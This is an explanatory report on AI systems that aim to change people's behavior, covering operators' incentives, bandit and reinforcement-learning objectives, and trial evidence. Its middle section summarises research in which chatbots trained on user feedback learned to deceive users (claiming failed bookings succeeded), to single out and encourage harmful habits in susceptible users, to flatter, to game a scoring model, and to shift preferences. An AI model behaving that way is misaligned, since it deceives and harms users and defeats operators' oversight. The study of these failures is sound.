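# Which Institution Should Operate AI Systems That Aim to Change Population Behavior

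## What are AI behavior-change systems, and why does it matter who runs them?

An AI behavior-change system is software that chooses messages, rewards or conversations to change what people do, and learns from how they respond. Insurers, employers, governments, nonprofits and technology companies run such systems, or plan to, so that people will exercise, take their medicine, attend cancer screening, save energy or spend less time online. The software can be much the same in every case, but institutions differ in the goals they set for it, the money they have at stake and the pressure they can put on people who ignore the messages.

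### A walking app

HeartSteps is an ordinary example. Academic researchers built the app for people who sit too much. A user wears a step-counting wristband and picks five times of day for possible messages. At each time, the app either sends a suggestion to walk, worded to fit the moment, or sends nothing. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 90-day trial of the second version, for people with blood pressure in the stage 1 hypertension range. Participants wore a Fitbit for a week and then installed the app. An algorithm decided when to send a suggestion and adjusted its decisions as results came in.

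A message of this kind is a nudge. A nudge changes how a choice is presented in order to steer people, without banning any option or significantly changing its cost. Behavior-change systems can also use stronger tools that are not nudges, such as a cash reward for walking 10,000 steps or a higher insurance premium for people who miss that target.

Researchers prefer to test whether such messages work with a randomized trial, which assigns people by chance to a program or a comparison group. Without random assignment, the groups can differ from the start, a problem called selection bias. For example, if employees who sign up for a walking program already walk 8,000 steps a day and the others walk 5,000, a comparison at the end of the year would make the program appear to add 3,000 steps a day even if it had no effect.

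The first HeartSteps trial randomized moments rather than people. Every participant had the app, and chance determined whether it sent a suggestion at each of five decision points a day. Over 42 days, each participant went through at least 210 of these small experiments, so the researchers could compare the half hour after a message with the half hour after no message. The app sent nothing to people who were driving or already walking. Accounts of the trial give different numbers. *Personalized HeartSteps* reports 37 participants and a 30% chance of a message at each point, while *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) reports 44 participants and a 60% chance. The percentages probably differ because the app sent two kinds of suggestion, one to walk and one to break up sitting.

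Steps in the next half hour are an easily measured proxy for what the researchers want, which is a lasting habit. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that by day 29 the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the walking suggestions. A system could therefore increase steps in the half hour after its early suggestions without making anyone fitter months later.

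Somebody also has to choose the system's objective, which is the proxy the software will try to raise. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey with HeartSteps as its case study, lists several candidates, including the step count after a message, how people feel about physical activity, and engagement, meaning how much people use the app. An app with the engagement objective would favor messages people like to open, whether or not they then became more active. According to the survey, too many messages also burden people and drive them away, so the designer must weigh a few more steps today against the risk that a user deletes the app next month. Whoever is in charge of the software has to make these choices, because no fact about the software settles them.

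### Operator, payer, vendor and user

The operator is the institution that decides what the system is for and runs it on people. The payer funds the system and judges whether it was worth the money. The vendor builds the software. The user is the person whose behavior the others hope to change.

The operator of a behavior-change system can be a different organization from the one whose brand appears on the screen. Suppose a software firm licenses a walking app to a bus company, which offers it to its drivers and asks for whatever settings cut sick days the most. The drivers' health insurer pays the license fee. The software firm is the vendor, the bus company is the operator, the insurer is the payer, and each driver is a user. If the app buzzes at 5 a.m. before an early shift, a driver won't find the reason in the software firm's privacy policy, because the bus company chose the hour.

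In other arrangements, one institution fills two roles. The HeartSteps researchers were both vendor and operator. Berry Street, an American nutrition-care company with more than 2,000 clinicians, merged in August 2026 with Healthify, the Indian maker of an AI nutrition assistant called Ria. Executives describe the merged company as the largest insurance-covered AI platform for metabolic health in the United States (Landi, 2026, *Berry Street merges with India-based Healthify to expand AI metabolic care*). It builds the assistant and runs the service, and insurers pay.

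A payer of this kind can influence the objective. If an insurer renewed only those contracts that showed weight loss within twelve months, the firm would have a strong reason to tune its assistant for fast weight loss, even if slower change lasted longer. A vendor's default settings may also have a large effect when the operator never looks at them. The operator is the institution with the authority to set the goal, but the payer and the vendor can influence it.

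### From nudge units to AI coaches

Institutions tried to change people's habits long before software could hold a conversation. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the word "nudge" with their 2008 book of that name. Two years later the British government set up its Behavioural Insights Team, soon known as the nudge unit, to test small changes to official letters and forms, and other governments followed. In the United States, employers expanded workplace wellness programs, with health screenings, coaching and step contests, and the Affordable Care Act of 2010 let them offer larger financial rewards. Most of these efforts used the same letter or contest for everybody, or at best varied it for a few broad groups. Apps such as HeartSteps then timed their messages for each person, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, made it possible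 for software to discuss a person's habits with them.

The best-known attempt to combine all this was Thrive AI Health, a company that Arianna Huffington and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2024 to build a personal health coach. Huffington had left the Huffington Post in 2016 and started Thrive Global, which sells behavior-change software to employers. According to Hagen's *OpenAI Startup Fund, Thrive Global launch new company Thrive AI Health*, the OpenAI Startup Fund and Thrive Global were the lead investors, and the Alice L. Walton Foundation also backed the company. DeCarlos Love, who had led work on health and fitness products at Google, became chief executive, and Stanford Medicine was among the research partners.

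*AI-Driven Behavior Change Could Transform Health Care*, by Altman and Huffington, sets out the reasoning behind the company. In the United States, 129 million people have at least one major chronic disease, and chronic physical and mental conditions account for 90% of the $4.1 trillion spent on health care each year. Sleep, food, movement, stress and social connection all affect these conditions, and all are part of life between doctor's visits. Altman and Huffington argued that existing reminders are generic, while an AI coach with access to a user's medical data and daily routine could make specific suggestions. It might suggest water with lemon in place of the third afternoon soda, or a ten-minute walk with a child after the 3:15 school pickup. It would also offer ordinary people some of what the wealthy get from trainers and chefs. With such tools, they wrote, the country could "finally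 reverse the trend lines on chronic diseases."

Few doctors would dispute that habits matter to chronic disease. It is less certain that precise advice would change the habits of enough people, for enough years, to show up in national figures. Altman and Huffington offered no trial of the coach, which did not yet exist. HeartSteps gives some reason for caution, since its suggestions were also tailored to the user's situation and their effect faded within a month, although that was a small study of an early app that could not converse. Sadowski (2024), in *Why an 'AI health coach' won't solve the world's chronic disease problems*, rejected the founders' conclusion within days and called their essay an advertorial. Money and working hours also limit what people eat and how they sleep. The founders acknowledged that chronic disease falls unequally across the population, but their example of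 help, a cheap, quick recipe to replace a fast-food dinner, is much less useful to someone on a night shift than to someone with a kitchen and a free evening.

The founders were less clear about who would be in charge. They promised that people's data would be used for their own benefit. They also planned to offer the coach both as a mobile app and within Thrive Global's products for businesses. In the business version, users would get the coach through their employer, who may want to use records of their sleep in ways they do not want. The essay called for privacy safeguards but did not address that conflict.

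### What became of Thrive AI Health

Four months after the announcement, reporters found a largely nonfunctional demo on the company's website, with a chat window and boxes for age, weight and medical conditions. According to TechCrunch's *Sam Altman and Arianna Huffington’s Thrive AI Health assistant* (2024), the company had fewer than ten employees on LinkedIn and had opened a sign-up list for a test version. It had also arranged to let subscribers to Function Health, a paid health-monitoring service, share their data with the coach.

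In January 2025, Eli Lilly, which makes the weight-loss drug Zepbound, announced that it had invested in Thrive AI Health. Mikhail and Ajemian (2025) reported in *Arianna Huffington’s Thrive Global inks novel partnership with pharma giant Eli Lilly* that Lilly also agreed to carry Thrive Global's recipes, lifestyle tips and stress-relief videos on LillyDirect, the website where patients book appointments and request prescriptions.

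Huffington later described the coach in an interview, Masters of Scale's *Arianna Huffington thinks AI could be a GPS for the soul*. New users would tell it their tastes in food, music and poetry and give it any medical data they chose to share. It would answer questions and also send prompts at suitable moments. With access to a parent's calendar, it could find ten free minutes after the school run and suggest a longer walk. The interviewer was still looking forward to general access to such a coach.

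An app called Thrive AI Health reached the Android and Apple stores in July 2025, from a developer of the same name that is probably the founders' company. AppGoblin's page *Thrive AI Health* lists estimates from spring 2026 of about 1,700 installs and 150 monthly active users for the Android version, and 200 installs and 41 active users for the iPhone version. These estimates are rough and would miss anyone who uses the coach through an employer's software. If they are close to right, too few people have used the public app for it to count as evidence for or against the founders' argument about chronic disease.

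In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health and MyFitnessPal to the chatbot. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). A chatbot becomes a behavior-change system when its operator sets out to make people act differently and adjusts the conversation according to whether they do. Explaining a blood test on request does not meet that definition. But OpenAI could turn ChatGPT into such a system for its many users through a product decision that outsiders might not notice.

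In 2024, Huffington and Altman called behavior change a problem that AI was "uniquely positioned to solve." By September 2026, Huffington's claims for AI had become more modest. In *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, Huffington (2026) responded to AI executives who expect to cure most or all disease within about a decade. She wrote that AI could personalize nudges but could not deliver those cures while ignoring human nature and free will. The following month, Thrive Global and the laboratory company Labcorp began selling the Thrive 5 Health Test. *Labcorp Partners with Thrive Global to Launch Thrive 5 Health Test* (Pennic, 2026) describes how the test combines three blood markers with blood pressure and body mass index, then pairs the results with very small daily actions that Thrive calls Microsteps.

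Thrive Global's advice reaches people through employers, a drug company, and a laboratory company. These organizations have different reasons for wanting a person to sleep longer or eat differently, and different kinds of power over that person.

### Five questions for any operator

Five questions bring out these differences. They apply to a city government as much as to a startup.

1. What does the operator gain when people change? The gain may be money saved, money earned or public approval, and it affects which changes the operator will pursue. Someone may want better sleep simply in order to feel better. An operator that profits only from lower blood pressure has little reason to help with that, unless better sleep happens to lower blood pressure too.

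2. How long does it bear the consequences? Walking at 40 may prevent a heart attack at 65. Turnover, the share of members or employees who leave an institution each year, determines how much of that benefit the institution will ever see. If a fifth leave each year, about a third of the original group remains after five years and about a tenth after ten. An operator in that position has a financial reason to favor results that come quickly.

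3. What can it do to people who refuse? A HeartSteps participant who ignored a suggestion lost nothing. Some institutions control a person's wages, insurance premiums or public benefits, and a friendly suggestion from one of them can feel like an order even when no penalty exists.

4. How easily can people leave? A person can ignore every message and still remain in a program that records where they go and how they sleep. Deleting an app takes a few seconds. If the program comes with a job or an insurance policy, a full exit may mean giving up the job or the policy.

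5. To whom does the operator answer? Shareholders, voters, donors, regulators and courts all hold some institutions to account, with varying speed and attention. The test is whether anyone outside the operator can find out what objective the system has, and can force a change if that objective harms users.

An institution may do well on some of these questions and badly on others. For example, one that expects to pay for a person's illnesses decades from now has a strong reason to care about that person's health, but it may expect to pay for that long because the person cannot leave.

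## How does such a system decide what to do, and what is it optimizing?

A behavior-change system repeatedly observes a person's state, chooses an action, measures the response and updates its estimate of what works. Software can do this thousands of times a day without human help, but the operator decides beforehand which actions it can take and which response counts as success.

### The loop

Suppose an AI walking coach checks on a user at 6 p.m. Its data show that she has taken 3,100 steps, that it is raining and that she ignored yesterday's message. It can send a suggestion, offer points for a walk, wait an hour or stay silent. Then it counts her steps for half an hour and adjusts its forecast for similar evenings.

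The measuring step becomes unreliable when people stop responding. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that a missing response may mean that someone has lost interest, not that nothing happened. An operator that discards missing responses will learn mostly from people who still like the messages, which is a form of selection bias.

A coach built on a language model follows a similar loop using text. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* (Shah, Buis and colleagues, 2026) describes one for people with systemic sclerosis, a chronic disease that often causes fatigue. When a user types that she was too exhausted to walk, the software combines her message with standing instructions, a running summary of her goals and symptoms, and passages from a library of program material. The language model then writes a reply.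 Safeguards scan the user's messages for signs of self-harm and keep the coach from making diagnoses. The model itself stays fixed, so the coach adapts to each person through the summary. The coach's objective is in the written instructions, which makes it harder to define precisely than a step count.

### Contextual bandits

Most health apps that learn during use rely on a method called the contextual bandit, according to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026). The name comes from the "one-armed bandit," or slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to try each of them while losing as little money as possible.

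Call the context *x*, the action *a* and the reward *r*. The context might be the hour and the weather, the action a type of message, and the reward the steps that follow. The system tries to choose the action with the highest expected reward in that context:

choose *a* to maximize E[*r* | *x*, *a*]

The system then records what happened and revises its estimates. It also has to explore, because if it always sent the message with the best estimate so far, it might never find that another message worked better.

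One common way to explore is Thompson sampling. Suppose users rate messages from 1 to 5. The system estimates a rating of 3.7 for a message about health benefits, with a standard error of 0.1, and 3.4 for a message comparing the user with other walkers, with a standard error of 0.6 because it has rarely sent that message. Each evening the system draws a random plausible value for each message and sends the one with the higher value. With these estimates, it sends the comparison message about three times in ten. As ratings come in, the uncertainty shrinks and the system almost stops sending the weaker message.

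Exploration means that some people receive a message the system predicts will be worse. It may benefit them too, since *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) suggests that occasional messages when a fixed rule would send none can help keep people engaged.

A bandit treats each choice as separate. If a third message today makes the user mute the app tomorrow, the basic method cannot account for that effect. According to *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), designers of recent health bandits work around this manually, for example by including the number of recent messages in the context.

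### When today's message changes next week

Full reinforcement learning accounts for the effect of an action on later states. The system estimates a value *Q* for taking action *a* in state *s*, which leads to a new state *s′*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

The value is the immediate reward plus the best value the system expects to obtain from the next state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If each step is a week and γ is 0.9, a reward ten weeks away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. If γ is 0.5, it counts for about 0.1%. (A related method, the restless bandit, rations something scarce, such as health workers' calls to new mothers, among people whose situations keep changing.)

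Liu and colleagues designed such a system for ADAPT, a trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients scheduled to start in fall 2026. The trial uses the HeartSteps app, and about half the patients will get the learning algorithm. For 36 weeks, the algorithm will decide twice a day, Monday to Saturday, whether to send an activity suggestion. Its reward is a weekly survey score of how patients feel about being active, because people who enjoy exercise are more likely to keep it up. The designers model two effects of a message. It may make activity more appealing, or it may become a burden, which makes the patient find the app less useful and benefit less from later suggestions.

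Twelve decisions therefore share one weekly score, and the algorithm must determine which of them helped. The researchers tested several versions on simulated patients modeled on 28 participants in an earlier trial. Versions with γ at 0.9 did better than those with γ at 0.5. Even with γ at 0.9, the standard algorithm did no better than flipping a coin to decide whether to send a message. Only a version that also estimated each decision's share of the weekly score did better than the coin flip, and its advantage was small unless the researchers assumed that messages had strong effects.

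The simulation shows that an algorithm may learn little about one person's long-term response from a few months of data, although a simulation based on 28 people cannot predict the trial's result. Steps taken in the next half hour are much easier to learn from, so even an operator that wants lasting change has a technical reason to settle for a short-term reward.

### Letting a language model write the message

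Bandits usually choose from a short list of fixed messages, and people tire of reading the same lines. In a hybrid design, the bandit picks a persuasive technique and a language model writes the message. *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (Song, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested this design in a 30-day study with 28 days of messages. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same data and added interviews with nine participants.

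The 54 active participants were mostly university students, averaging about 22 years old. Each day they answered questions, such as how confident they were that they would exercise, and wrote a few lines about their situation. The software then picked one of five designs at random to produce that day's message. Every message used one of four techniques: tracking one's own activity, stressing the benefits of exercise, stressing the downsides of inactivity, or comparison with other people. Participants rated 941 messages.

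| Design | What picked the technique | Source of the wording | Average rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | Chance | Psychologists | 2.62 |
| Bandit with templates | Bandit | Psychologists | 2.76 |
| Language model | Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with history | Language model | Language model | 3.89 |
| Hybrid | Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |

The language model raised ratings by about a point, while the bandit added nothing detectable. In the interviews, people said they wanted the reply to address what they had written. Someone who mentioned a relative's death and got a generic reply felt ignored, and choosing better among the four templates could not have fixed that.

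The bandit's formula may be another reason. Song and colleagues give the expected rating as the sum of a term for the person's context and a term for the technique. The context therefore raises or lowers the expected rating of all four techniques equally and cannot change which one ranks highest. A bandit built this way can learn which technique people like best on average, but not which one suits someone who lacks confidence that day.

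The language models stressed the benefits of exercise in 60–70% of messages when they chose the approach themselves, while the bandits chose more evenly among approaches. Several interviewees valued that variety because it exposed them to approaches they would not have picked. Messages about benefits got the highest ratings and messages about costs got the lowest. The gap was about 0.8 points, or about 0.5 after adjusting for other differences, including which design had produced the message.

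The study shows which messages people liked but gives little evidence about whether they walked more, because the bandit's reward was the rating and the researchers did not report step counts as an outcome. Only 28 people completed motivation surveys both before and after, during an exam period, and their answers showed no clear change. The language model's messages were also longer than the templates, which may explain part of their advantage.

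### One coach, five objectives

A rating, a step count and a survey score can each favor a different message. So can the objectives of different institutions. Imagine a coach with three possible evening messages:

- **Brisk walk:** a suggestion to walk fast for 30 minutes.
- **Gentle stroll:** a suggestion to walk slowly for 15 minutes.
- **Team contest:** an invitation to open the leaderboard and bring a friend into the program.

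The brisk walk improves fitness most but occasionally injures a knee, while the stroll improves fitness less and causes fewer injuries. The contest gets people to look at their phones and recruit friends, but many of them don't walk any farther. The invented numbers below are for 1,000 users who receive one type of message every evening for a month, with the best result for each objective in bold.

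| Operator and objective | Brisk walk | Gentle stroll | Team contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer: claims saved within a year | $2,000 | **$3,000** | $1,000 |
| Employer: days of absence avoided | 4 | **9** | 2 |
| Health agency: healthy days gained over ten years | **400** | 250 | 100 |
| Nonprofit: new enrollments reported to a donor | 5 | 5 | **60** |
| Technology platform: minutes in the app | 6,000 | 5,000 | **30,000** |

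The insurer and the employer would send the message suggesting a stroll, the health agency the one suggesting a brisk walk, and the nonprofit and the platform the one about the contest. Each operator would supply its own reward, *r*, and the same bandit algorithm would gradually come to favor the message that earned the most of that reward, without anyone writing a rule to prefer it.

How long an operator counts results can also change the answer. Suppose the brisk walk saves $5,000 a year in treatment but causes a one-time $3,000 in knee injuries, while the stroll saves $3,500 a year and causes a one-time $500 in injuries. After one year, the stroll has the higher net savings, $3,000 compared with $2,000. If the habits and their savings last a second year, the brisk walk moves ahead, with $7,000 compared with $6,500. An insurer whose members often leave would receive little of that second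 year's savings.

None of these objectives depends on what the user wants from the evening, which may be to be left alone.

### When the proxy parts from the goal

Even an operator with a good goal has to rely on a proxy, such as step count for fitness. The two usually rise together, but if a cash reward depends on steps, someone can strap their fitness wristband to a dog and raise the count without getting fitter. A system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the cases where the score overstates the real benefit.

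More searching can make this worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on chatbots trained with human ratings, describes how generating more candidate answers and keeping the one with the highest score favors answers with extremely high scores. An answer with such a score may be excellent, or it may flatter a user's false belief.

Meta ran into a proxy failure with its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company improved these chatbots over 15 versions to increase engagement. Engagement is too slow and indirect a measure to train on, so the developers built a scoring model to predict which replies people would find engaging, and trained the chatbot to raise that score.

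The scoring model rated the twelfth version's replies above the old ones in 70.7% of comparisons. Successful versions had usually reached 50–65%. But in a week-long randomized test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to raise its scores in ways that did not increase engagement among real users. The developers then capped this rate at 65%, and later versions raised engagement again.

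They also found problems with the thumbs-up button as a training signal. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was saying thank you and good night, so a model trained on those clicks could learn to favor flattery. Users rarely rewarded a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later.

Meta caught the failure because it could compare the score with actual engagement. But engagement is a proxy for whether the conversations benefit people, and a test that measures only engagement cannot show whether they do. Health apps have the same problem. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* leaves open whether success on their short-term rewards leads to lasting health.

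Optimization can also produce harms that the score doesn't measure. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They checked each model for five kinds of harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation. Despite instructions to stay truthful, harmful content increased in nine of the ten pairings of model and content type. Most of it remained uncommon. For one model, false claims in sales pitches rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4%, while disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%. Real people also preferred the trained model's sales pitches, in 56% of 925 comparisons.

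### Raising the score by changing the person

A system can satisfy people's existing preferences better or change those preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for junk food. If the assistant's objective is her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about health, which leaves her eating badly but content.

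Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects how she judges an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both the state of the world and θ, and the reward for an outcome, *R*<sub>θ</sub>, depends on θ.

Their simplest case concerns Bob, whom a recommender system can expose to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the first exposure, which scores −100, but it converts him, and each later exposure scores +100. The total over three rounds is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it grows with each additional round. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans three or more rounds ahead, even though he would have objected at the start.

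Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob, but it does not solve the problem in general. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. The ADAPT designers have good reason to plan many weeks ahead, since the burden of too many messages appears late. But planning that far ahead would also make slow changes to a person's preferences more rewarding.

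Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which version of a person should judge what the system does, and found flaws in all of them. If the person's initial preferences always count, the system can lock her into views she would otherwise have outgrown. If her final preferences count, the system has an incentive to shape them. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as having no system, and in cases like Bob's that leaves the system doing nothing.

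Behavior-change systems raise this problem unusually directly, because their whole purpose can be to change what people like. ADAPT aims to make heart patients feel better about exercise. Mathematically, it could look much like Bob's recommender, with some discomfort at first and higher scores once the person's feelings have changed. Yet most people would approve of ADAPT and object to Bob's recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept that the formal structure may not determine which influence is good, so someone has to judge it by a standard from outside the model, such as the user's own informed wishes.

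*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether working chatbots would learn manipulation when trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, chatbots learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users could not see the error and gave bad news a thumbs-down. In therapy-like conversations, they learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to single them out and behaved well with nearly everyone else, so average results would hardly show the harm.

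The obvious remedies worked poorly. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking case stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips instead. Extra safety training improved scores on standard tests but did little to stop the harmful behavior.

These were simulations with fairly small models, in settings the researchers chose because they expected trouble, so they don't show how often a commercial coach would do the same. Most of the experiments also concern ways to win approval rather than lasting changes in what people want. But a reward that some users would give for the wrong reasons was enough to produce the behavior, without a malicious operator or an instruction to deceive.

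Hofer and colleagues found a milder effect in real people. Their nine interviewees ranked ten messages, learned how the software had produced each one, and ranked them again. Messages from the plain language model dropped and templates chosen by a bandit algorithm rose, though the wording had not changed. The sample is small, but the result hints that an operator might be able to raise its ratings by describing its software differently.

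Later work considers influence that builds up over months. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), which favors personalization, calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually turns its own objective into something users seem to want. Retraining could strengthen the effect if users get used to a chatbot's habits and start to rate them more highly, and the company then trains the next version on those ratings. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) calls this a plausible way for a trait to grow stronger with each version, although its experiments with another kind of repeated training rarely produced such growth. Knowing about the risk may not fully protect users. In a mathematical model from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), false beliefs grow even in people who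 suspect the chatbot of flattery.

Ordinary product testing can miss changes in user behavior. AI companies often test a new model by having it answer old conversations, but *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change what they attempt in response to the model they have. Replaying last month's conversations therefore cannot show what people would ask the new model to do after using it for a month.

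## How much can AI change what people do?

AI systems can change what people do, usually by a modest amount. In the largest test comparing an AI health coach with human coaches, the AI app did about as well over a year. Short conversations with chatbots have led people to sign petitions and to report spending less time on social media. There is less evidence that AI produces bigger or longer-lasting changes than older methods.

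Much depends on the comparison. A chatbot may look powerful next to no help at all and unremarkable next to a good leaflet.

### An app against human coaches

About 98 million American adults have prediabetes, blood sugar that is above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. Doctors can refer them to the Diabetes Prevention Program, a yearlong course on diet and exercise, usually with a human coach. Many never start, often because the sessions don't fit their schedules.

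Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, randomly referred 368 adults with prediabetes and excess weight to one of two versions of the course. One was an app, paired with a digital scale, that used reinforcement learning to send personalized notifications about weight, food and activity. It did not converse with users. The other was led by human coaches over video, starting with 16 weekly sessions. After the referral, the researchers did not encourage people to take part.

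To succeed, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below 6.5% all year. By month 12 they also had to lose 5% of their weight, lose 4% and exercise 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c by 0.2 percentage points. In the app group, 58 of 183 people succeeded (31.7%), compared with 59 of 185 (31.9%) in the human-coached group.

This was a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most a tolerable amount worse than the accepted one. The researchers set that amount in advance at 15 percentage points. The app's success rate was 0.2 points lower than the human coaches', and allowing for chance, the true shortfall could have been as large as 8.2 points. That is less than 15, so the app passed, but this does not prove the two are equal. If human coaches succeed with 32% of people, the data are still compatible with an app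 that succeeds with 24%.

The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how many people would have succeeded anyway. Some people lose weight on their own after a worrying test, and HbA1c can drift by 0.2 points without treatment. The argument that the app is better than doing nothing relies on earlier research. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025), people who complete a human-led program are 58% less likely to develop diabetes. But only half of the human-coached group in the new trial completed their program.

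The app's clearest advantage was access, with 93.4% of its group starting and 63.9% finishing, compared with 82.7% and 50.3% of the human-coached group. But this higher participation did not lead to more successes. The app may have helped each user less, or it may have attracted less motivated people who would not have started a course with fixed hours. Comparing only the finishers would not settle this, because of selection bias.

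The results for the separate parts of the goal don't clearly favor the app or the human coaches either. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a systematic review, reports that 16.9% of the app group and 20.0% of the human-coached group lost at least 5% of their weight, but the app group exercised more, with a median of 210 minutes a week compared with 174.

Participants liked the human coaches better than the app. EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients* describes a follow-up study in which human coaching scored higher on every aspect of a 30-item questionnaire. The app's best score was below the human coaches' worst. At the end of the year, 46.5% of the app group said they would have preferred a human, while 31.5% of the human-coached group would have preferred the app. A payer that looked only at the clinical results would consider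 the two programs equal and choose the cheaper one.

### What a language model adds

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested a conversational coach by giving 54 people an exercise app for four weeks. Everyone could plan workouts, get reminders and watch a garden on their phone's lock screen grow as they exercised. About half also got Beebo, a chatbot that helped them make a plan and revise it when it rained or they felt unwell. Beebo used motivational interviewing, a counseling style that uses questions to draw out people's own reasons for change.

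Both groups became more active, and the number of people who exercised at least 150 minutes a week doubled. Data from their wearable devices showed no clear advantage for the Beebo group, although its members spent more than five times as long in the app. They did report more enjoyment of exercise, a stronger belief that their activity was doing them good, and less guilt about missed workouts. One had never before thought of digging holes in the garden as exercise. But people mostly credited the weekly plan, the app's garden and the notifications with keeping them on track, and a few wanted Beebo to push them harder.

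The study was too small to detect a small or moderate effect of Beebo on activity, so it may have missed one. The doubling is also hard to interpret, because everyone had volunteered for an exercise study and knew that researchers were tracking them. James Landay, a senior member of the team, says in Stanford University's *An AI health coach could change your mindset* that the version without Beebo was hard to beat, because few commercial apps have features like the garden. The researchers suggest that better attitudes may keep people exercising for longer, which a four-week study could not test.

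*LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of student dormitories in Beijing, did find a measurable change in behavior. For five weeks, 233 students received weekly reports on their electricity and hot-water use. One group got the report as text, another as an image, and a third as an image with suggestions that a language model wrote for each student, based on past use, earlier messages and a library of conservation tips.

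Compared with the weeks before the messages began, electricity use fell by 14.1% in the text group, 16.0% in the image group and 32.4% in the group with personal suggestions. The difference between the text and personal-suggestion groups was about 20 kilowatt-hours per room over the five weeks. Hot-water use fell by 4.3%, 11.5% and 14.1% in the same groups, but the differences between them could be due to chance. Hot water may be harder to save because a shorter shower in a Beijing winter is uncomfortable, unlike turning off an unused lamp.

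The electricity advantage appeared by the second week and lasted through the fifth. Three months later, students said they had mostly kept up their new habits, but the researchers did not check their meters. They also dropped more than a quarter of the students from each analysis, largely because of missing or implausible readings. No group received similar tips without personalization, so any concrete advice might have worked as well.

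The dormitory result may differ from Bloom's because the dormitory comparison group got less help. Bloom's basic app already helped people plan, while the basic dormitory report told students how much they used but not what to do about it.

### Three ways to talk about social media

Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavioral Interventions at Scale with AI*, compared styles of conversation. In December 2025 they recruited 2,719 people in Britain and the United States who spent about three hours a day on social media. Each talked with a chatbot for about 14 minutes, in one of four conversations:

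- **Change talk** used motivational interviewing and steered people toward their own reasons to cut back.
- **Decisional balance** was similar but gave equal time to the benefits of social media.
- **Direct persuasion** presented research on harms, argued back and pressed people to commit to a specific rule.
- **A neutral interview** about daily routines served as the comparison.

| Difference from the neutral interview | Change talk | Decisional balance | Direct persuasion |
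|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation right afterward (standard deviations) | +0.52 | +0.21 | +0.43 |
| Motivation two weeks later (standard deviations) | +0.15 | +0.07* | +0.16 |
| Price they would pay for an app blocker | +$0.82 | +$0.15* | +$0.35* |
| Daily use they predicted | −25 min | −15 min | −39 min |
| Daily use they reported two weeks later | −11 min* | −12 min | −24 min |

*\*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.*

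A gain of 0.52 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of motivation to about the 70th. Two weeks later, that person would be at about the 56th.

The researchers tested whether people would give up money to cut back by having them choose between a year's access to the app blocker and various cash bonuses. Participants knew that the researchers would carry out the choices of 100 randomly selected people. The neutral group valued the blocker at $3.00 on average. Change talk raised that by 27%, which is hard to explain as mere politeness to the researchers.

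Direct persuasion produced the largest reported drop in use, even though change talk raised motivation slightly more. Chopra and colleagues attribute the drop to direct persuasion's emphasis on concrete plans. People in the direct persuasion group were more likely to use tools such as their phone's built-in time limits, which require less moment-to-moment willpower, but these people also found the conversation more irritating.

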